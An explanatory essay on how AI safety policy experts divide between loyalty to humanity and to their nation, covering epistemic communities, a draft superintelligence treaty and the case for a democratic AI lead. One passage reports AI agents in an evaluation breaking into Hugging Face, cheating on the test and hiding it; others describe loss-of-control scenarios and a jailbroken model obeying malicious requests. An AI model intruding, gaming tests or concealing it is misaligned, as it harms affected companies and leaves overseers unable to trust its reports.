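# Loyalty to humanity and loyalty to the nation among AI safety policy experts

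## Experts, shared values and the two loyalties

AI safety policy experts advise governments, companies and the public on the severe dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, but they give different reasons for this work. One expert calls AI a danger to humanity, because a system that escaped human control could kill people in any country. Another calls it a danger to the country, because the country's enemies could attack with AI and its rivals could overtake it. Both can still ask for an independent safety test of every powerful new model before its developer releases it.

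Both reasons appear in real advice. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that leading scientists from East and West jointly called AI safety a "global public good", meaning a benefit that reaches every country regardless of who pays for it. *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, describes weak testing as a gap in how the United States governs new risks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals in the US Congress that would each set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. An expert could support all three proposals for either reason.

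Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them.

An incident in July 2026 was a small example of AI systems acting against human wishes. OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in a cybersecurity evaluation, and roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to hide it, according to Senate testimony reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small forecasting nonprofit, testified at the same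 hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he worries that if far more capable systems did something similar, people might not notice until it was too late.

The experts here are researchers, think-tank staff, company policy staff and officials who advise on severe AI risks. Senators are the audience for that advice. The field has no clear boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that it includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would cover biased hiring software as well as human extinction. The paper then argues that people in the field often speak and act in ways that do not fit such a broad definition. The dispute over loyalty to humanity and loyalty to the nation is mostly about the severe risks.

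The group also includes experts from outside the United States. More than 90 experts from several continents worked on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s to the founding of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety body. So when an expert thinks of "the country", they may mean China or Britain.

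### Haas on epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to explain why governments sometimes coordinate their policies on technical problems that their leaders barely understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. Part of the answer was a certain kind of expert network. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also speak with authority on what policymakers in that domain need to know. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.) The members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

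1. Principled beliefs, which are beliefs about what is right or worth protecting. These give the experts their reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs, which are beliefs about what leads to what. From these the experts work out which policies would produce which results.
3. Notions of validity, the standards by which they weigh evidence and settle arguments among themselves.
4. A policy enterprise, meaning a common practical aim. Haas added that members presumably pursue it because they think human welfare will gain.

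In AI, one principled belief is that nobody may gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. One causal belief is that racing makes accidents more likely, because a developer in a hurry will cut its testing short. Records of how long companies test their models in close and loose races could show that the causal belief is wrong, but no record could disprove the principled one. Neither belief leads to a policy on its own. Someone who thinks that racing causes accidents but does not mind accidents has no reason to slow developers down.

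Haas used the distinction to tell epistemic communities from the other groups that take part in making policy.

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Economists as a whole are a profession in this scheme. A school within economics, such as the Keynesians, can be an epistemic community, because its members also share a programme. The consequence for AI is awkward. Experts who agreed on how AI becomes dangerous, but not on whom to protect from it, would count as a profession, however often they signed the same letters. (Whether AI safety experts meet the four criteria today is a matter of evidence, though Kalish, in *Existential Risk*, credits them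 with many of the attributes.)

On Haas's account, an expert community that loses its consensus should also lose authority. Ministers and legislators turn to experts when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis, and the experts' power comes mainly from their claim to knowledge. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. A politician can then pick the faction whose advice suits them and point to its credentials. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, hypothesized that a more cohesive community is likely to have more influence on policy.

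Cross also argued that experts are persuasive because their policy goals come from their knowledge, and that they lose authority if those goals seem to come from somewhere else. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross discusses, asked whether experts might simply reflect their own domestic cultures and strategic interests. An American who recommends an American lead in AI is open to that suspicion, as is a company employee who recommends rules that suit the company. Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain* notes that members of the field differ in how much they stand to gain, financially and professionally, from the spread of AI.

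Suspicion isn't proof, as Haas's example of atmospheric scientists on a corporate payroll shows. They stuck to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs. Haas also offered a more general test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group. If new facts undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

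It is less clear how much agreement a community needs. Haas allowed for intense internal debates that end in a new consensus. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and found that they were influential even though they were split into several factions, with some common ground and common rivals. Claire Dunlop, another of the critics in Cross's survey, objected that Haas never made clear which of the four criteria does most to explain what experts want. The answer matters a great deal for AI, because experts with different loyalties can belong to one community for a long time if causal beliefs and a common aim explain most of what they want. If principled beliefs explain most of it, their alliance is weaker than it looks and may last only as long as both loyalties happen to lead to the same policy.

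### The two loyalties

Experts with cosmopolitan values believe that every person counts equally, whatever their country, so they see AI risk as a wrong done to humanity as a whole. Experts with national-security values believe that their first duty is to the safety and standing of their own country. Philosophers have long argued over whether such partiality is defensible, but it need not mean indifference to deaths abroad. The difference between the two views matters when a policy would make the world as a whole safer at some expense to the expert's own country, or the country safer at some expense to everyone else.

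Haas's first criterion requires members of an epistemic community to share values, but it doesn't specify which ones. Haas does trace the solidarity of such a community partly to "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment", and the fourth criterion mentions human welfare. But Haas also accepted that a community can be national and advise mainly one government, though its influence would probably be less sustained than that of a transnational one. A group of American experts devoted to American security could therefore qualify, and so could a worldwide group devoted to humanity. It is harder to say whether a single network with both kinds of member would qualify.

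People often confuse national loyalty with support for a democratic lead, the aim that democracies, usually with the United States in front, stay ahead of authoritarian states in advanced AI. An American can want this lead out of national interest, for the safety and standing of the United States. But an expert can also want it for the sake of everyone, including people in China, because they believe governments that voters can remove are less likely to use powerful AI for oppression. A Kenyan or a Canadian can hold this view without any loyalty to the United States.

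Hypothetical cases help to tell the aims apart. If France overtook the United States in AI, an expert who wants America ahead would see it as a substantial loss, while one who wants democracies ahead would mind very little. If China became a stable democracy and then took the lead, someone who had opposed a Chinese lead only because of China's form of government should be fairly relaxed about it.

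### Value, factual belief and wording

An expert's public position combines values, factual beliefs and wording. Values concern whom or what the expert wants to protect. Factual beliefs are what the expert thinks is true, including what a policy would do. Wording is the language the expert chooses for an audience. Readers see only the wording directly, so they can easily mistake it for the expert's values or factual beliefs.

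People may say "we must stay ahead of China" for different reasons. One speaker may value America's standing most and see second place as a loss in itself. Another may value everyone equally but believe that China would not slow down if America did, and that a Chinese lead would leave people everywhere worse off. A third may mainly fear loss of control, but choose this wording because they want money for safety testing and have noticed that legislators listen when someone mentions China.

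Much of the argument at the September hearing was about facts. Senator Gary Peters worried that slowing AI development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst, who also wanted stronger safeguards, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego disagreed, asking why a country that has severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy. Nobody in the exchange that Liu reports disputed that America's position matters; they disagreed about what Beijing would do. A senator whom Gallego convinced could therefore drop the objection to slowing down and remain just as loyal to the United States.

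People can also cite rivalry with China to argue for more safety rules. IANS reported in *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) that, at an earlier Senate hearing, lawmakers of both parties warned that America could lose its technological edge to China unless it strengthened its safeguards. So readers cannot tell from the sentence about staying ahead which policy the speaker favours.

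Experts have good reasons to borrow this language. Cross surveys research showing that experts are more persuasive when their goals fit the existing norms of the institution they address. Cross adds that governments are more likely to consult security specialists when threats to national security have suddenly grown. An expert concerned only about loss of control might well mention China when testifying to a homeland-security subcommittee. Kokotajlo did not mention China in the five-minute opening statement, but this is weak evidence about Kokotajlo's values, as a mention would have been.

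Arguments for global cooperation can also draw on national interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by scientists from many countries, describes AI as a technology that "does not respect borders", but it argues for cooperation from self-interest. It argues that all nations and companies gain from sharing certain safety information, even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. A reader with purely national values could accept this argument in full.

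Talk of humanity can also accompany a national grievance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a chapter whose heading includes "a Community with a Shared Future for Humankind", a standing phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The chapter also discusses the harm that "technological blockades" do to global cooperation, a complaint Chinese officials often make about American controls on chip exports. The authors may sincerely count every person equally, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they do.

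To find out what experts actually believe, Haas recommended reading their early publications, testimony, speeches and biographies, and interviewing them. For AI, the early publications are probably the most useful, because many of these experts wrote about the risks before they had a government to persuade. It also helps to ask what would change an expert's mind. If China verifiably stopped training frontier models, an expert who had wanted an American lead only out of fear of a reckless rival could accept a smaller lead, while one who wanted it for the country's standing would see a chance to extend it.

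## The argument that AI risk is a danger to all of humanity

The case for treating AI risk as a danger to humanity rests on four premises. Two are factual and two are about values:

1. An AI system that escaped human control would harm people whoever had built it (factual).
2. Misuse of AI and accidents with it cross borders (factual).
3. Every person has an equal claim to protection (value).
4. No state may impose such a risk on people elsewhere who have not agreed to it (value).

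The conclusion is that the remedy must be common, so that every country able to build dangerous AI accepts limits on it.

If people lost control of a superintelligent AI, the harm would probably spread across borders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI whose goals nobody intended would still have reason to acquire both. It could copy itself over the internet to computers in many countries, and it could harm people without any hostility by using up resources they need. Being overtaken by a rival, an older danger of arms races, mainly harms the country that falls behind, but loss of control would harm the winner too. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn of "a race that all humanity could lose".

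An expert can accept all this and still think loss of control is unlikely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

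The claim about misuse applies to some dangers more than others. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) gives the example of a biological weapon designed with the help of AI, which would threaten people whether or not their governments were allies. A cyberattack on a water system, by contrast, does most of its damage in one country, which can do a good deal to protect itself.

The factual premises alone would give most governments a reason to cooperate, since even an American who cares only about Americans doesn't want an AI to kill them. The values matter when the country taking the risk stands to benefit from it. Suppose an American project had a 95% chance of making Americans far richer and safer, and a 5% chance of killing everyone. An expert with purely national values might decide the benefit was worth the risk. People outside the United States, who outnumber Americans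 by more than twenty to one, would face the same 5% risk with no say in the decision and perhaps little of the gain. The consent premise rules out such a gamble even if it is a good bet for the United States.

The argument also needs the factual premise that no country can remove the danger alone, though its supporters often leave this unstated. If one careful country could protect everyone by building superintelligence first, the other four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. Supporters of a democratic lead believe something close to this. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

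### Statements from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

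Two signatories, Andy Weber and Mark Beall, had worked at the US Department of Defense. Weber was an assistant secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, and Beall directed AI strategy and policy. Emanuel Adler, whose study of the nuclear arms controllers helped to establish the idea of an epistemic community, also signed.

The center kept the sentence short to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. The statement contains no remedy and no view on who should bear the burden of one, so an expert could sign it and then recommend a treaty, an American lead in AI or more research.

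The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced more detailed demands. Bengio, Zhang, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the computer scientist Andrew Yao started the series at Oxford in October 2023. The participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on systems that can deceive their creators, or copy or improve themselves without human help.

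In Venice in September 2024, they warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Futurism. They also began to describe institutions under which, Noema reports, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and countries could shut out of their markets anyone who ignored global standards. At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in 2025, they again called for red lines, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

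The newest statement came from a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories asked states to recognise "the common threat" of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They expected criminals and terrorists with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack powers within a year.

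Loss of control comes up only near the end, as one of the wider risks ahead. The emphasis on attackers probably makes cooperation easier to promote, because Washington and Beijing both want to keep such attackers out of their own power grids. The signatories mention national security themselves. Each country would also carry out many of their measures at home, such as building its own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. These measures are a much weaker common remedy than a treaty.

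Signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence go much further and call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme technological risks, released the statement on 22 October. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories that day, and the institute later counted almost 65,000.

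Several signatories had spent years working on American security. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents. Susan Rice had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Jon Wolfsthal had been a senior director at the National Security Council. Wolfsthal called human-level AI "a common challenge for all of humanity". But the signatures are poor evidence of cosmopolitan values, because a prohibition would protect Americans too. Beall signed both this statement and the 2023 one, but *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) also argues for export controls, deterrence and military use of AI.

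The demand for public support turns the consent premise into a policy. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked and people found it unacceptable. But the poll the institute released covered only adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Of those polled, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

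### The draft treaty

The 2025 statement leaves open how a prohibition would work, and even whether one country could adopt it alone. Scher and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a draft agreement, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

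The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

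Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s perform about 10²² operations a week, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. To find hidden clusters, governments would check sales records, satellite images and electricity use, inspect suspicious buildings and protect whistleblowers. The United States and China would each run their own checks, because neither would trust the other's.

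Limits on training would not last long without limits on research, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a run small enough to escape monitoring would, in a little over four years, produce a model as good as one from a 10²⁴-operation run today. By the same arithmetic, a run at the legal limit in December 2026 should already produce a model at least as good as DeepSeek-V3. The draft would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Inspectors would interview the people with the necessary skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

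An executive council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to consent to any new decision. Countries that stayed out could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would lose its right to such chips, and the others could still act against it if it moved towards superintelligence.

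Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might get there in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other before major training runs.
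3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The stages are a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. They have practical appeal because governments could begin the first two without agreeing to stop anything.

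Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. An expert with cosmopolitan values need not count giving up the American lead as a drawback, unless they think the lead protects people elsewhere, but an expert with national-security values could consider it the most serious one.

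Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse the powers they would gain to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is a little inconsistent with their doubt that developers will solve alignment in time, since those few people would gain such power only if they could control the system. Their stronger answer is that extinction would be worse than either outcome.

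### Verification and legitimacy

A smaller group of countries could agree on rules much sooner than the whole world. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan, writing for the Toda Institute, welcomes Amodei's call for binding safety tests but argues that a coalition of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy.

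To verify compliance, inspectors need access to the places where the danger may arise, some of which are in countries that the coalition would exclude. The rules are legitimate only if those who have to obey them had some part in writing them. Ryan points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to biological and cyber risks because their hospitals and cyber defences are weak, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

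Ryan concedes that inspection may be very hard. In 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and the talks collapsed. Ryan treats this difficulty as a reason to start designing inspections early. The United Nations General Assembly would open a process on verification that draws on arms control experience, and the most exposed states would have a central role in setting standards. A body with wider membership than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

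The MIRI draft does much better than a democratic coalition on the verification test, because China would be part of the agreement and American inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. It does little better on the legitimacy test, because two governments would write the rules for nearly two hundred countries.

Wider participation could also change the purpose of the rules. The organisers of a United Nations dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026 gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A process that gave every government an equal voice might therefore do more to spread AI than to limit it. Ryan's proposal would be fairer than MIRI's, but it might do less to prevent the danger that both are meant to address.

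### Whether governments could enforce an agreement

Many critics object that nobody could enforce such an agreement. Rendall and colleagues, who want to avoid a race, share some of these doubts. They question whether states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Scher and colleagues reply that for now frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from very few manufacturers, and that large data centres are visible from space. They count on the research ban to keep it that way. They think the measures would probably be sufficient if governments acted soon, but say that new methods needing less computing power could undermine them.

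The nuclear record supports both sides. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built one despite sanctions. The world has so far survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that it might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence. An agreement on AI would therefore need a better record than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they take as their model.

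Enforcement would be hardest against the two leading members, the United States and China. Either could block any new decision by the council, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. In practice, the agreement would hold only while both governments preferred it to a race.

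Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to stop in mid-2025, but they expect the political will to follow if leaders understand the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that Chinese leaders might do so. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international", and its own safety body, CnAISDA, calls AI governance vital to the future of humanity. These are only statements, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement. Still, the statements are evidence against the claim that China would refuse on principle.

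The objection is strongest against an agreement that has to last for decades. An agreement that held for five years could still be worth having if researchers used the time well, though Scher and colleagues warn that five years might not be enough.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a different objection in *Existential security*. They were writing about existential risks in general, in reply to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed a security policy for the survival of humanity. Security scholars use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. They call it "macrosecuritisation" when the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as humanity.

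Hobson and Corry argue that humanity cannot speak for itself, so someone has to decide what it needs and which emergency measures are justified, and the people best placed to do so are already powerful. The result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite acting through the existing hierarchy of states. They add that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, and that talk of a single humanity hides how unequally people create extreme risks and suffer from them.

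The documents give this objection some support. In 2025, a poll of Americans was used to represent the views of humanity. The scientists at the International Dialogues speak about the danger to everyone, but no public chose them. The MIRI draft would let two governments deny chips to any country outside the agreement, for the safety of "all life on Earth".

Better procedures can meet part of the objection. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026). This is a broader base than any open letter has, although most countries nominated nobody. Scher and colleagues would let more states join their council, and they argue that leaving the decision to a few company heads would be far less democratic than leaving it to governments.

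Hobson and Corry's objection also does not affect the factual premises. If an uncontrolled AI would kill people everywhere, it would do so no matter how unfairly the experts who gave the warning were chosen. The objection weakens the step from a common danger to a common remedy, because a remedy can apply to everyone and still serve mainly those who wrote it.

The consent premise, that no state may impose a grave risk on others without their agreement, makes it awkward for the draft's supporters to defend a ban that two states impose on everyone else. Supporters can answer that stopping someone from endangering others is different from endangering them, much as a town may stop a factory from poisoning its river without the factory's consent. This answer works well for training runs that might lead to superintelligence, but less well for a country that never planned any and wants a large chip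 cluster for its hospitals. That country could still have the cluster if it joined, but on terms that Washington and Beijing had written.

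## The argument that democracies must stay ahead

Supporters of a democratic lead often share the fear that people could lose control of AI. Many of them would also welcome an agreement with China to limit the danger, but they doubt that Beijing would accept one or keep to it. They therefore want democracies to reach powerful AI first. Their argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, and no agreement will prevent it (factual).
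2. Whoever leads in AI will gain great military and political power (factual).
3. Authoritarian governments would use that power to repress their own people and perhaps to dominate others (factual).
4. Such repression and domination would be a grave wrong (value).
5. A clear lead gives the leader time for safety work, and a close race does not (factual).

Supporters conclude that safety requires democracies to stay ahead. Most experts, whether loyal to humanity or to the nation, would accept the argument's value premise, so the dispute is largely about the facts. But the conclusion doesn't specify whose safety is meant, and supporters give three different answers.

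### Why a lead might matter

Dario Amodei of Anthropic defends the first premise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, so if one company refused to build it, others would build it almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more specific reason to doubt treaties in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that governments that feared superintelligence enough to sign a treaty would also understand that a rival a few months ahead might stay ahead permanently. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. A ban on superintelligence would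 be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to cheat would gain a great deal. The chip monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty would weaken this argument if it made cheating slow and easy to notice.

Aschenbrenner expected AI that could match people at all mental work as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny. The forecast looks less bold now that AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).

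On the second premise, Amodei imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. A government could assign ten million copies to weapons research and another ten million to making drones. A country three years behind might then be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

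Aschenbrenner drew a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a year or two, a one- or two-year lead could be just as decisive.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought it likely that a country with superintelligence could find and destroy even hidden submarines and mobile launchers. Amodei is less sure, and says only that nobody should rely on the nuclear deterrent when so much is at stake. The second premise is hard to test because no country has ever had such an advantage. Better technology also matters less in limited wars, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

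Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that AI could remove this check. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not achieve. Aschenbrenner feared that robotic police loyal to one leader would end coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship could become permanent.

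Aschenbrenner defends democracy on the grounds that nobody knows what the right values are, so people need a system in which they can still correct their mistakes. This defence does not depend on American values being correct.

A lead alone would not prevent this repression. If China's government got the same AI two years after America's did, it could still use that AI to repress its own citizens. Supporters of a lead therefore need a plan for using those two years to make AI safe and to influence what rivals do with it.

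### How fear of racing fits with support for a lead

People who warn that racing is dangerous seem to contradict themselves when they ask their own side to stay ahead. In an interview in early 2025, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei how he had come to support controls on chip exports when the AI safety community had warned about races for years.

Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". If the United States and China were level at every stage, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and either would fall behind if it stopped for safety. Amodei agrees with opponents of American safety laws that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. But if America were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front.

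A country can get further ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei favours export controls because slowing the rival down leaves more time for care, whereas speeding up leaves less. Within the West, a law can bind every company at once, so none has to fear that its competitors will skip the safety work, but no such law can bind both the United States and China. Amodei thought cooperation with Beijing was worth trying but would probably achieve little without compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. He added that such evidence might change things, so even the argument's first premise is conditional.

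This is a coherent position, but it depends on the size of the lead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and hoped for 12 to 24 months by 2028. Amodei had told Schneider that a gap of more than two years was not feasible. A six-month delay could have used up the whole lead in 2026, and would use up a quarter to a half of the lead Anthropic hopes for. Aschenbrenner thought that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

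The leader must also be willing to use its extra time for safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". A lead would normally shrink if the country ahead was using it for safety, unless that country was slowing its rival even more. Amodei's plan for regulation partly addresses this problem. Independent testers would have to examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. Such a law would make companies use some of the lead for safety whether they wanted to or not.

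Anthropic's evidence that close races make companies careless is weaker than its evidence that Chinese companies are careless now. The company reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they are weak evidence that American companies would be more careful with a longer lead, because they compare countries, not close races with less competitive ones.

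### Whom the lead is for

Supporters can want democracies to lead for the sake of their own country's citizens, democracies as a group, or humanity, with democracies acting as trustees. They may recommend the same policy for years and still disagree about when it has achieved its purpose.

| Whom the lead is for | Why share AI's benefits abroad | What would make the lead unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
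| The nation's own citizens | To win allies and customers | Very little, since even a friendly country can be a rival |
| Democracies as a group | To strengthen and enlarge the coalition | The main rivals becoming democracies |
| Humanity | Because people everywhere have a claim to them | Any arrangement that protected everyone better |

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, used the language of the national version: AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". An op-ed by Amodei and Pottinger (2025) spoke of an advantage for "the U.S. and the free world", which could fit either the national version or the democratic one. (Matt Pottinger is a former US deputy national security adviser.)

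*Situational Awareness* mostly makes the democratic version of the argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the United States must win", but he hoped for a healthy lead by an alliance of democracies. In his plan, once it was clear that America would win, America would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of "noninterference in their affairs". This might well prevent a war, but it would leave Chinese citizens under the kind of AI-equipped dictatorship that Aschenbrenner feared. Someone who wanted the lead for humanity's sake could accept that only to keep the peace.

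Amodei's entente strategy is closer to the trustee version. Amodei proposed it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and credited a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation, with roughly the same plan. It works in stages:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly and keeps key resources from its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
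3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
4. Its remaining adversaries become so isolated that they do better to give up competing and take the same offer.

Amodei hoped this strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The same essay describes dignity and equality as promises "that we owe to every human being on earth", a cosmopolitan value that the strategy is supposed to serve.

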